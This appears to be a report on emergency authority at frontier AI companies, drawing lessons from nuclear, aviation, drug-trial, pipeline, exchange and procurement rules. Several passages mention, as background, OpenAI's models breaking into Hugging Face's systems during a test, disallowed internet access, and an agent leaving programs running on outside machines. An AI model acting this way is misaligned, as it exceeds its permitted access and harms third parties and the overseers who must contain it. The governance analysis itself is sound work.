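xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, had the clearest emergency provision of the five. If xAI determined that letting a system keep running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, it would temporarily shut the system down completely until it had developed a more targeted response. This has a trigger, an action and an end point, and it is restrictive. The trigger depends on the company's own judgement, though, and the provision did not name who would make that judgement or when the directors would hear of it. The sexualised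 images that Grok produced around the start of 2026 may not have met xAI's definition of a catastrophe, which illustrates how a rule written for the worst cases can leave executives without guidance in a serious but smaller one.

These companies may have tightened their rules since, as frameworks change quickly. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026.

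### What companies may have in private

No frontier AI company appears to publish a cap on emergency spending, an expiry time for emergency actions, or a deadline for the board to ratify them. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to designate someone else to make decisions, but it does not specify who takes over if the chief executive cannot be reached and has designated nobody.

Some of these rules probably exist but are unpublished. Companies of this size normally have a schedule of delegated authorities, and private companies seldom publish theirs. OpenAI has an unpublished incident plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic promised in 2025 to write procedures for the theft of model weights, and may still have them. loops says the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust is not public, and suspects that a private agreement with investors gives one director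 additional powers. Any of these documents might contain limits or consent requirements that would apply in an emergency outside working hours.

Anthropic and OpenAI both halted tests quickly in July 2026, so somebody at each company evidently had permission to act, or believed they did. The public record does not show whether that permission would have extended to withdrawing a major product or halting the company's largest training run.

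Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this secret. A thief who knew that two particular executives had to agree before anyone could disconnect a cluster might try to keep one of them from answering the phone. An extortionist could use a published spending cap to decide how much to demand. But it wouldn't obviously help an attacker if a company disclosed how soon its directors must hear about an emergency action and how long the action can last without their vote.

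## How do safety-critical industries let people act first and report later?

Nuclear plants, aircraft and drug trials all operate under strict rules, but the law lets people break them in certain emergencies. These permissions are much more specific than anything frontier AI companies have published. Each one defines who may act and under what conditions, and most set a deadline for reporting.

| | Nuclear power, US | Aviation, US | Drug trials, US | Drug trials, UK |
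| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act | The company that holds the reactor's licence | The pilot in command | The sponsor or an investigator | The sponsor and the investigator |
| Trigger | The public needs immediate protection, and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | An apparent immediate hazard to participants | An immediate hazard to participants' health or safety |
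| What they may depart from | Licence conditions and technical specifications | Any of the general flight rules, as far as the emergency requires | The approved trial plan | The approved trial plan |
| Who must agree first | A licensed senior operator, or someone more senior | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| How soon they must report | Within one hour | To air traffic control as soon as possible after departing from its instructions; in writing only on request | To the ethics board within five working days; to the regulator afterwards, with no fixed deadline | In writing within seven days |

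### Nuclear power

An American nuclear plant's licence and technical specifications limit how staff may run the reactor, but following them in an unforeseen accident could make matters worse. In July 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, voted 5–0 to propose a rule for such cases (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The final version appeared in April 1983.

Under the NRC rule, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the public needs immediate protection and no equally protective action within the rules is "immediately apparent". The second condition stops staff from breaking a rule for convenience, but it doesn't require them to search at length for alternatives.

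At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, according to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice to the industry. If more senior staff are available, they decide instead, and they need neither a licence of their own nor a licensed operator's agreement. An industry template had required both the top manager and a senior operator to agree. The NRC said plants could keep this stricter arrangement but did not have to.

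On that reading, rank can replace technical qualification. This could easily happen at an AI company, where a chief executive may outrank everyone who can interpret the monitoring data. The stricter template seems better when there is time for two people to speak.

The plant must then tell the NRC within an hour that its staff broke a rule. It has four hours to report an ordinary shutdown that its technical specifications require, according to *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

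The duty to report continues during the event. The plant must immediately report any worsening of conditions, how well its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This last requirement would be valuable at an AI company, because staff could report unexplained behaviour without first having to prove that it was dangerous. It could have alerted someone senior to the disallowed internet access that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026.

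### Aircraft

A pilot's emergency power is much broader. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot is the final authority on operating the aircraft and may depart from any of the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need anyone's agreement, and has to send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report only if the agency asks for one.

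The eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* requires a pilot who departs from air traffic control's instructions to tell the controllers as soon as possible, who can then keep other aircraft out of the way. The pilot can explain the decision after landing. A pilot who receives priority in an emergency must also send a detailed report within 48 hours if the controllers' manager requests it, even if the pilot broke no rule.

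The rule for pilots works without a list of permitted actions partly because the pilot shares the danger. An executive who halts a cluster or publishes a model's weights bears the consequences less directly, so a board has less reason to grant such open-ended discretion.

### Drug trials

A drug trial follows a protocol, a detailed plan for who receives which treatment and how researchers monitor participants. The sponsor, usually a drug company, normally has to submit an important change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get an ethics board's approval before making it. But the Code of Federal Regulations allows the sponsor to make a change immediately if it is meant to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants, and requires the sponsor to notify both bodies afterwards. The doctors who run the trial can also act without the ethics board's approval when necessary to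 remove such a hazard.

The reporting deadline is hard to find. The emergency provision refers to the eCFR's *Exemptions from IRB requirement*, which gives five working days but is about the emergency use of an experimental product. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's ethics office (IRB) allows five business days for trials of medical devices and 14 for all other studies. A board that wants a prompt report from its executives should state the deadline, in hours, in the grant of emergency authority.

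British law uses a similar trigger. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, the sponsor and investigator may take "appropriate urgent safety measures" against an immediate hazard. They used to have three days to send written notice to the regulator and an ethics committee. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* extended this to seven days, effective 28 April 2026. During a pandemic that seriously threatens health, no fixed deadline applies, but the sponsor must give notice as soon as possible.

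The longer deadline applies only to the written notice, which must explain what sponsors did and why. Sponsors must still contact the regulator within 24 hours, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. An AI company's board could split its reporting requirement the same way, with a phone call that night and a full account some days later.

The sponsor of a clinical trial can take urgent measures to protect participants at once. If a measure requires lasting changes to the trial's documents, the sponsor must submit them for approval as soon as practicable, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The regulator can also disagree that the measure was urgent. The sponsor therefore cannot use an emergency to redesign the trial permanently without review. An AI company could similarly let an executive stop a training run overnight but require the directors to approve any lasting change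 to how the company trains models.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an Occidental oil platform in the North Sea. The fire killed 167 men, and 62 escaped, according to *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan.

The first explosion came at about 22:00. The Claymore and Tartan platforms kept sending oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper. According to an account reposted on the blog moonmetrix, Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. A valve on Piper appears not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other platforms could flow backwards and feed the fire.

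According to the same account, shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference, but the other platforms could not have released the pressure in their gas lines quickly enough to help. The disaster was so large mainly because of the contents of three high-pressure pipelines, according to SPE. The gas line from Tartan burst at about 22:20, so managers had at most 20 minutes to keep the burning oil from weakening it.

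BTW Media says that the operators of the platforms connected to Piper, including Claymore, controlled production and shutdown on their own installations, and that Piper's manager had no direct control over them. If so, the people in danger on Piper depended on operators elsewhere who had the power to stop the oil. Popular accounts often say instead that Claymore's manager was waiting for permission from shore.

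Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, concluded that senior staff on the Claymore and Tartan platforms were unprepared for an emergency of this kind. They knew that Piper was on fire, but stopping production was expensive and they had no rehearsed rule for when a fire on another platform required it. Written authority to stop might not have been enough to make them act. A trigger such as "stop if a connected platform reports an explosion" would have helped more, because managers would not have had to judge how serious the fire was.

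AI companies are also connected to systems they do not control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not switch off the test. Unlike the platform managers, OpenAI's staff did not know they were contributing to someone else's emergency. Even so, an AI company should probably treat a credible report of harm from a connected company as an emergency trigger, and tell its staff to stop first and establish the cause afterwards.

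### Stop-work authority and Colonial Pipeline

Many industrial companies give every worker stop-work authority, which is permission to halt a task that looks dangerous without asking a manager or fearing punishment. American regulations require it for offshore oil and gas operations, where anyone on the site may stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Only the person with ultimate authority over the site can decide that the danger has passed and work may resume.

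The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast, tested this kind of authority. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the events to a Senate committee that June.

Shortly before 05:00 on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer on the company's business network. The employee told a control-room supervisor, who issued a stop-work order for the whole pipeline because the attack might spread to the systems that ran it. Staff began the shutdown at about 05:55 and had confirmed by 06:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

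The company made one of its most expensive possible operating decisions in little more than an hour, on a supervisor's order. The possibility that the attackers could reach the controls was enough for the supervisor to act without knowing how far they had got. Waiting for proof might have given them time to do so.

Blount told the senators that he himself had decided to pay the ransom. By the next day Colonial had paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, for a tool to unlock its data. On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 bitcoin, which had fallen in value to about $2.3 million.

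The shutdown and the ransom need different limits, although both were responses to the same attack. The shutdown caused far greater business losses and public disruption, but Colonial could reverse it. The company had no ordinary way to get the bitcoin back, and recovered most of it only because federal investigators obtained the key to the criminals' account. In the invented case, a $2 million spending cap would prevent the chief executive from making such a payment alone, but would not delay a halt to the cluster.

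Restarting the pipeline took much longer than shutting it down. Colonial began to resume operations at about 17:00 on Wednesday 12 May, almost five and a half days after the shutdown, and fuel supplies took several more days to recover. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting its system manually, and that this had contributed to the fuel shortages.

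Companies often describe a halt as temporary without knowing how long a restart would take. The chief executive in the invented case expects to lose at most 18 hours of computing before the board meets, but that assumes the cluster can restart as soon as the directors vote. If staff must first check thousands of machines for intruders, the loss could be several times larger. A company can measure the restart time in a drill, so that fear of an unknown loss does not deter the executive from acting.

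### Protective and commercial reasons

The nuclear and drug-trial rules allow people to break other rules only to protect someone, not to save money, meet a deadline or keep up with a competitor. The pilot's rule is less explicit, but it applies only in an in-flight emergency, which does not include running late.

Sometimes a nuclear plant temporarily breaches a technical specification and would have to shut down, even though shutting down would not make it safer. The plant cannot use its emergency power merely to avoid the shutdown. It has to ask the regulator not to enforce the requirement, and the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes the separate procedure for doing so.

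Although the rules focus on protection from accidents, a nuclear plant may also depart from its licence when national security objectives immediately require it. But an act of Congress or a presidential order must establish the emergency, and the government sets the objectives and communicates them through the NRC. The plant's executives cannot decide for themselves that national security requires them to break a rule. AI companies sometimes make similar arguments about competition with foreign rivals, and a board could reasonably refuse to let executives invoke emergency authority on those grounds.

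Stopping is also easier than starting under these rules. According to the eCFR, a sponsor can end a drug trial at any time by withdrawing its application, but it generally has to wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before starting one. Under the newer earthquake standards, if a nuclear plant shuts down because of an earthquake, its operator must show the NRC before restarting that the features needed for safe operation have no functional damage. The rules in three industries with very different technology all require more justification for a restart than for a stop, though the general case for treating restrictive actions differently depends on more than these examples.

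An executive acting for a protective purpose can still take an expansive action, such as publishing a model's weights to help outside defenders counter a stolen copy. The nuclear rule's second condition would help, because the executive would have to consider whether any adequate response within the rules was immediately apparent. Giving the model privately to a few trusted defenders might well be such a response. A board should therefore limit emergency authority by an action's effects as well as its purpose.

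### What an AI company has, and what it lacks

These emergency rules depend on qualified people, a safe condition to aim for, and an outside body to report to. An AI company has each of these only in part.

The NRC licenses reactor operators individually, and only licensed operators, trainees and a few others may handle a plant's controls. No government issues a comparable licence to the person who halts an AI cluster. A company can still name the people who may do it, train them, and test them on realistic incidents, which would at least keep the authority from falling to whoever happened to be on call. This would be weaker than a licence, because the company could lower its own standard or replace someone who kept stopping expensive runs.

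A nuclear reactor has a known safe shutdown condition, although staff must keep removing heat after the reaction stops. Some of its protective systems act without a human decision, as automated trading halts do on stock exchanges. A halted training run needs no cooling to stay safe, and staff can usually resume it from a saved copy. Halting the run is therefore a good default when the danger is inside the cluster.

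That default does not solve every problem in the invented case. Stopping the cluster may interrupt the copying, but it cannot disable weights that a thief already has or stop programs that an AI agent may have left running on other companies' machines. Withdrawing a public model can also do harm if hospitals or security teams depend on it. Drug regulators face a similar problem. When the FDA suspends a trial, patients should normally stop taking the experimental drug, but the agency can let them continue if that is safer. An AI company needs to work out in advance which customers would need a gradual withdrawal, because staff will not have time to do so at 02:00.

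The largest gap between these industries and AI companies is in outside supervision. The NRC takes emergency reports at any hour, partly because it may have to act to protect the public. A nuclear plant has one hour to report a departure from its technical specifications, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. At most AI companies, the board is therefore the first body outside management that could hear about an emergency action, and it will hear only if someone has a duty to report it.

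Regulators can also miss problems. Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the fire. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that their findings were in "striking contrast" with the evidence the inquiry heard. A board that relies on executives' reassuring summaries could also be wrong about whether its emergency arrangements work.

People with no direct responsibility for a nuclear plant's emergency programme must review all of it, including its drills, at least every 24 months and report the results to corporate and plant management. An AI company could adopt this partial remedy without waiting for a new law by sending its directors a similar review that includes the measured time from the first alarm to a complete halt.

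## What happened when financial firms and exchanges faced emergencies?

Financial emergencies are unusually well documented, because people who lose money sue and regulators investigate. In 2022 the chief executive of the London Metal Exchange (LME) used a power his board had delegated to him, and the English courts upheld his actions. In 2012 staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no working procedure for stopping a faulty program. In 1980 the board of COMEX, a New York commodities exchange, voted for emergency limits on silver trading although some board members stood to gain from them.

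### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's main market for industrial metals. It is a for-profit company with a legal duty to keep trading orderly. Its board had delegated all day-to-day business to the chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain. A sister company, LME Clear, stands between every buyer and seller and covers the loss if one of them cannot pay. It protects itself by collecting margin, a cash deposit that grows as a trader's position loses value.

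On Monday 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose by more than 65%. Traders who had bet on a falling price bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Several members of the London Metal Exchange (LME) paid their margin late.

At 16:00 that day the Special Committee, a sub-committee of the board with its own emergency powers, considered capping the price. It decided that a cap needed more work, and most of its members expected the price to fall. That evening, executives told the regulator that they would reassess the situation between 08:00 and 09:00 the next morning, but trading reopened at 01:00.

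Two official accounts cover the night in detail. One is the High Court judgment by Swift and Bright in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). The other is the *Final Notice* (2025) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, explained why it was fining the exchange.

| London time, 8 March | Price per tonne | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:22 | $50,225 | Staff in Hong Kong email four London mailboxes that nobody reads overnight. They report that Shanghai's exchange has automatically halted its own nickel trading |
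| 04:49 | $60,000 | Hong Kong staff switch off the price bands, the LME's automatic limits on price movements |
| About 05:30 | Under $70,000 | Chamberlain wakes and checks the price |
| About 05:50 | Over $70,000 | He concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 06:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 07:30 | About $80,000 | Executives hold a 25-minute remote meeting and confirm that trading will stop |
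| 08:15 | Over $80,000 | Nickel trading stops |
| 09:00 | No trading | Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives discuss the night's trades for 52 minutes |
| 12:05 | No trading | The LME announces that it is cancelling every nickel trade since midnight |

The executives wanted to stop trading before members' next margin payments fell due at 09:00. With nickel at about $80,000 a tonne, members would have owed another $19.75 billion, and LME Clear expected at least five of them to default. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults in what its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called a "death spiral".

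The executives still had to decide what to do about the trades made before the market stopped. If those trades stood at their agreed prices, the margin calls might start the spiral. The executives considered letting them stand while calculating margin from Monday's closing price, but Farnham said this would leave LME Clear with too little cash if members defaulted. Changing the prices would have bound traders to deals they had never agreed to. The remaining option was to cancel trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose to cancel those made after Monday's close, the last point he trusted.

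The High Court put the value of the cancelled trades at about $12 billion, and the FCA put it at $13.4 billion. Elliott, an investment group, said it had lost $456 million in profits, and Jane Street, a trading firm, said it had lost $15 million. The LME had consulted neither firm, though several members worried about margin had contacted Chamberlain that morning. The cancellation notice also delayed deliveries, which required the Special Committee's consent, and the committee approved the notice by email. Nobody took formal notes of the meetings.

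### Why the courts upheld the cancellation

Elliott and Jane Street challenged the cancellation of trades but did not criticise the decision to stop trading. They argued that Chamberlain had cancelled the trades to protect some members at other traders' expense, without consulting the people who would lose or finding out why the price had risen.

The judges, Swift and Bright, rejected the claims in November 2023. The LME's board had the power to cancel trades and had passed it to Chamberlain through its general delegation, so he did not need a further vote. He could use it only in exceptional cases. No rule defined an orderly market, and within about 20 minutes of waking he had decided, using his phone and his own knowledge, that this one was disorderly. The judges accepted this because he did not need to know the cause. It was enough that the price no longer reflected the metal's value and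 that no news explained the change.

Elliott appealed and lost. The High Court had given the LME wide discretion over whom to consult, but Males held in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) that a court must decide for itself whether a procedure was fair. Males still found the LME's procedure fair. The 08:15 notice had warned that the LME might reverse trades, which gave traders nearly four hours to object, and Elliott could not identify anything it might have said that would have changed the result. Waiting another day would have been dangerous because members at risk of default could still trade other metals.

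After losing in the High Court, Jane Street said that exchanges should cancel trades only with "rigorous analysis and utmost consideration", as Tobin and Desai reported in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023). The company had a point, and the rulings do not really address it, because the judges asked whether Chamberlain's decision was lawful and rational, not whether he could have made a better one.

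The case gives an AI company's board some reassurance that an executive with properly delegated power may act on a clear danger before anyone understands its cause. That reassurance is stronger for a halt than for a permanent step, since the traders accepted the suspension but fought the cancellation for more than two years. Chamberlain also had nearly four hours between announcing the two. If an AI company had that long between halting a cluster and taking a permanent step, such as deleting a compromised model, it could probably get at least some of its directors on a call.

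By statute, nobody can claim damages from the LME over its regulatory decisions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. An AI company would lack that protection. Everyone who traded on the LME had also agreed to rules that let it cancel trades, and an AI company can copy this by reserving a right in its customer contracts to suspend access immediately.

### Why the regulator still fined the exchange

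In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British investment exchange. The fine was for poor preparation between January 2018 and the morning of the suspension, not for stopping the market or cancelling trades.

The trading operations team was the only group watching the market in real time, but it had to leave any decision that the market was disorderly to senior managers. Overnight, the team was usually two people in Hong Kong, who had phone numbers for managers in London but little guidance on when to call. One manager told the FCA that management had not wanted to be "prescriptive".

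The LME had trained the team to look for typing errors and runaway trading programs, but not to treat deliberate trades at extreme prices as a possible sign of disorder. Nobody told them that the Special Committee had discussed a price cap, or asked them to call if nickel kept rising. The handover email they received said that London staff had switched off the price bands during the day to let trades through, and warned that the same might happen again. So when traders complained at 04:49 that the system was rejecting their orders, the team switched off the bands and emailed managers who were asleep.

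The FCA and the High Court disagree about how much switching off the price bands mattered. According to the FCA, the bands had been limiting price movements to $6,000 an hour, and without them the price rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes. The High Court heard evidence that staff would have let genuine trades through anyway, and concluded that switching off the bands had no real effect on the price. The FCA seems more convincing on the speed of the rise, since even a limit that staff keep adjusting by hand slows trading. On either view, a phone call at 04:49, when the price was still around $60,000, would have reached Chamberlain about 40 minutes before he happened to wake up.

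Chamberlain cancelled the trades before he and his colleagues learned, on about 9 March, that the bands had been off. The LME did not tell the FCA until 19 May. The FCA blamed misunderstandings within the LME, where few people outside the trading operations team knew how the bands worked. The LME also had no reliable record of when staff had changed the settings that night. An AI company could easily have the same problem if engineers disable monitoring tools during an incident and nobody logs it. Its directors would then judge the executive's decision without knowing what state the systems had been in.

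The LME also commissioned a review from Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm, which reported in January 2023. It found that several traders had built up large bets on a falling nickel price and spread them across different brokers. Three of the ten largest positions were entirely outside the exchange, so the LME could not see them. In its response, LME (2023) welcomed the recommendation to give its risk staff an explicit duty to identify and prevent extreme events. Chamberlain told Reuters that the review was "a good and fair report", according to Euronews (2023).

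But the review offers no opinion on whether he was right to stop the market, as the law firm Katten notes. A board that commissions a similar review after an AI emergency should ask it to assess the executive's actions as well as the causes. Otherwise the board may learn how a thief got in but not whether the shutdown came too late.

The LME had given the power to the right person, and he used it within hours once he knew about the problem, but it had no rule telling two people in Hong Kong when to wake him. A rule to call him if the nickel price rose another 10% would have been enough. Much the same lesson applies to an AI company, where the people watching the systems at night are also unlikely to be those who can withdraw a product. For model weights, the rule might be to call about any large transfer out of the cluster that the person on duty cannot explain within a few minutes.

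### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software to send orders to stock exchanges. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and on that server incoming orders set off a program that Knight had stopped using years before. The program kept buying and selling because it could not detect when it had filled an order. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

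The SEC described the failure in an order of October 2013. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, the firm had no adequate written procedure for responding, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point it removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began running the old program too.

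Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The firm paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

Knight lacked a practised way to stop trading more than it lacked the formal power to do so. A board resolution authorising the chief executive to halt trading would have achieved little, because 45 minutes is barely enough time to find the chief executive and explain the problem. The staff operating the system needed a standing instruction to disconnect it first and look for the cause afterwards.

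The $2 million limit shows that a spending cap written in a policy document restrains only people who have read it. If an AI agent can rent computers or make payments, the company has to build the cap into the systems the agent uses.

OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At Knight's average rate of loss, a 30-minute delay would have cost about $300 million. Half an hour may be reasonable for many tests, but a company should allow much less time for diagnosis when the harm is growing by the minute and a pause would do little damage.

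The comparison is limited because Knight was losing its own money and could watch the losses mount, so its staff had a strong reason to stop as soon as they knew how. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, they harmed another company, and the damage would not have appeared in OpenAI's own accounts. An AI company therefore needs its stopping rule even more than Knight did, because its staff may not feel the harm of carrying on.

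### Silver on COMEX

Silver cost about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 and about $50 in January 1980. Two Texan brothers, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, had bought enormous amounts of silver with their associates. On 7 January, the COMEX board limited how many silver contracts one trader could hold. On 21 January, it largely restricted trading to closing existing contracts, so almost nobody could make a new bet on a rising price. By late March, silver was below $11.

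COMEX's board included people from firms that traded silver. Some of these members or their firms had bet on a falling price, so they stood to gain from the limits they voted for. The Hunts accused the board of changing the rules to rescue its own members.

The board may still have been right. In 1988 a New York jury found that the Hunts had conspired to manipulate the silver market, which is the kind of danger emergency limits are meant to stop. But the members' interests made it hard to tell whether they had acted to protect the market or themselves, and a good result would not reveal their motive.

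American courts gave exchanges considerable protection in such disputes. In a 1984 case about potato futures, a federal appeals court in New York held that traders who sue over an emergency measure must show that the exchange acted in bad faith. They could do so by showing that self-interest was the main reason for the measure, even if the measure was reasonable.

In 1992 Congress required exchanges to adopt rules on conflicts of interest, and in 1999 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, set out the details. Before a vote on an emergency measure, the exchange had to check whether any board member, or that member's firm, had positions that the measure could affect. Anyone with a direct and substantial financial interest had to stay out of the discussion and the vote. The board could let such a person join the discussion, but not vote, if it needed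 their expertise or their presence for a quorum.

### A financial stake in staying open

COMEX's conflicted members had a financial reason to intervene, but executives at an AI company usually have a financial reason not to, because withdrawing a model stops the revenue it earns. The board therefore has less reason to suspect the motive of an executive who halts a profitable product, and should look harder at a decision to leave the product running or to restart it. The people who judged in June 2026 that the flaw in Fable's safeguards was narrow may well have been right, but they worked for Anthropic, which was selling Fable.

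An AI company could not simply copy the American rule. Many of its directors and nearly all its executives are likely to own shares or options, and excluding all of them might leave too few people for a quorum. A workable version would disregard ordinary shareholdings and exclude people with a special interest in the decision, such as a director employed by the cloud provider that rents out the cluster, an investor in a rival that would gain the lost customers, or an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date. Those people could answer the board's questions, then leave before the vote.

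The LME, a commercial company, also had a stake in the decision, because cancelling the trades protected LME Clear from defaults. Elliott argued that this was an improper purpose, but Males disagreed because the decision served the market as a whole. A financial interest therefore does not automatically make an emergency decision improper. However, the LME had a public duty to keep its market orderly, and traders could ask a court to check whether it had used its powers for that purpose. A customer or member of the public who thinks an AI company has kept a dangerous model online to make money usually has no similar recourse, so the check has to come from directors who have nothing particular to lose if the model stays offline.

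## How do public bodies limit emergency spending and powers?

Elected councils and legislatures, like company boards, meet too rarely to approve every urgent act. Many let officials act first, within limits set out in public statutes or regulations. Some limits cap how much an official may spend, and others cap how long the official may continue without a vote.

### Repairs without competing bids

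A California city normally has to advertise a large construction job and let contractors bid for it. California's *Public Contract Code section 22050* lets the city council skip the bidding in an emergency. Four-fifths of the council must vote for this, and the minutes must contain substantial evidence that the work is necessary and cannot wait for bids.

The council can also delegate this decision in advance, again by a four-fifths vote, to the city manager, the chief engineer or another unelected official. An official who uses the power must then explain to the council why there was no time for bids and why the work was necessary.

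The power covers only repairing or replacing a public facility, any directly related action that the emergency immediately requires, and the supplies and services for that work. It suspends only the bidding rule, whereas Grossmont's chief executive may do whatever is imminently necessary to protect life and property.

Suppose a sewer main collapses in a city whose five-member council meets on the first and third Tuesdays of each month and has already delegated emergency powers to the city manager.

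| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Wednesday 6 January 2027 | The main collapses. The city manager hires a contractor that afternoon without seeking bids |
| Tuesday 19 January | The manager explains the decision at the next regular meeting. Four of the five members must agree that the emergency work needs to continue |
| Tuesday 2 February | The council reviews the work again. A temporary pipe is now carrying the sewage, so the council ends the emergency work |
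| After 2 February | The city advertises the permanent replacement and takes bids |

The first review must ordinarily take place within seven days. It can wait until 19 January only because a regular meeting falls within 14 days of the manager's order. If the council met only on the first Tuesday of each month, its next regular meeting would be 27 days after the collapse, so it would have to hold a special meeting by 13 January.

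Section 22050 has no spending cap and no final end date. For port districts, the California Public Contract Code lets the board spend "any sum needed in the emergency" if four-fifths of all its members vote for it. Control comes from requiring repeated votes. On a five-member council, two members can end the exemption from bidding by voting against it, and the council can't renew it if two members are absent.

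Some legislators thought the four-fifths rule was too strict for a large disaster. The California Legislature's *AB2502*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, proposed letting county boards skip bidding by a simple majority in a "significant emergency". The four-fifths rule carries a risk because a disaster that makes emergency work necessary may also keep board members from attending.

An AI company's board could copy the repeated vote, but it would have to consider what happens when a vote fails. If a city council does not renew its emergency, the city goes back to taking bids, which is slower but safe. But if a board needed a four-fifths vote to renew a cluster halt, two of five directors could restart the cluster by voting against renewal. The Californian rule suits an expansive action, such as waiving a safeguard, much better because the safeguard returns if the vote fails.

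Section 22050 also has a gap that would matter more to an AI company than to a city. If the city manager ends the emergency work before the council's first review, the council does not have to vote on whether to continue it. This makes sense for a sewer repair, because there is nothing left to continue. But an AI company could halt a test on Monday and restart it on Wednesday, and the board would have nothing to renew at its next meeting. OpenAI's two-day halt in July 2026 could have ended without a board vote under such a rule. A board should therefore also require a review of emergency actions that are already over.

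### Higher purchasing limits

The United States government gives its purchasing officials more freedom in an emergency by raising the amounts at which stricter procedures begin. In 2025, it began rewriting its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), in plainer language. Almost every agency now uses the new text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), although the government only began turning it into formal rules in June 2026.

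Fox Rothschild's *Update FAR 2.0 Parts 18, 39 and 43 Released* (2025) explains that the rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation removed most of the procedural guidance on emergency purchases. The higher limits for these purchases remain. Below the micro-purchase limit, an official can usually buy from one supplier without asking others for a price. Below the simplified limit, officials can use a shorter form of competition. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) lists the amounts that took effect in October 2025.

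| | Ordinary limit | Emergency limit, inside the US | Emergency limit, outside the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micro-purchase | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Simplified purchase | $350,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

Agencies can exceed these figures, unlike Grossmont's $25,000 cap. An agency can still sign a $3 million contract, but it has to follow its fuller procedures. An AI company could likewise let one executive approve small emergency purchases, require a second signature for larger ones, and involve a director only in the largest.

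Part 18 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* requires the head of the agency, rather than the official who signs the contract, to determine that an emergency purchase supports one of several kinds of operation, such as the response to a major disaster or recovery from a cyber attack on the United States. The agency head can delegate this decision, because FAR powers are delegable unless the text states otherwise. Even so, the rule separates the decision about whether there is an emergency from the decision about what to buy, whereas SANDAG's policy gives both to its chief executive.

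The FAR also avoids the ambiguity in Grossmont's cap. Part 1 of the *FAR Overhaul* measures a contract by its full expected value, including every option to extend it. In the invented case, the forensics firm might offer one month for $1.8 million, with an option for a second at $600,000. Under the federal method, the contract is worth $2.4 million and exceeds the company's $2 million cap as soon as the executive signs it, even if the company never uses the option.

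The emergency limit for small purchases has become less important. Before Congress changed the law in its defence bill for the 2017 financial year, the ordinary micro-purchase limit was $3,500 and the emergency limit inside the United States was $20,000, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019). The emergency limit was then nearly six times the ordinary one. It is now less than twice the ordinary one, because the ordinary limit has more than quadrupled while the emergency limit has risen by a quarter. The emergency limit used to cover only military contingencies and nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks, but it now also covers cyber attacks, natural disasters and foreign disaster relief.

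Each change may have been sensible, since a low limit wastes officials' time on trivial purchases, but together the changes have made quick buying the normal procedure for anything under $15,000. A company's emergency limits could likewise stop making a difference if the board raised its ordinary limits every few years without reconsidering the emergency ones.

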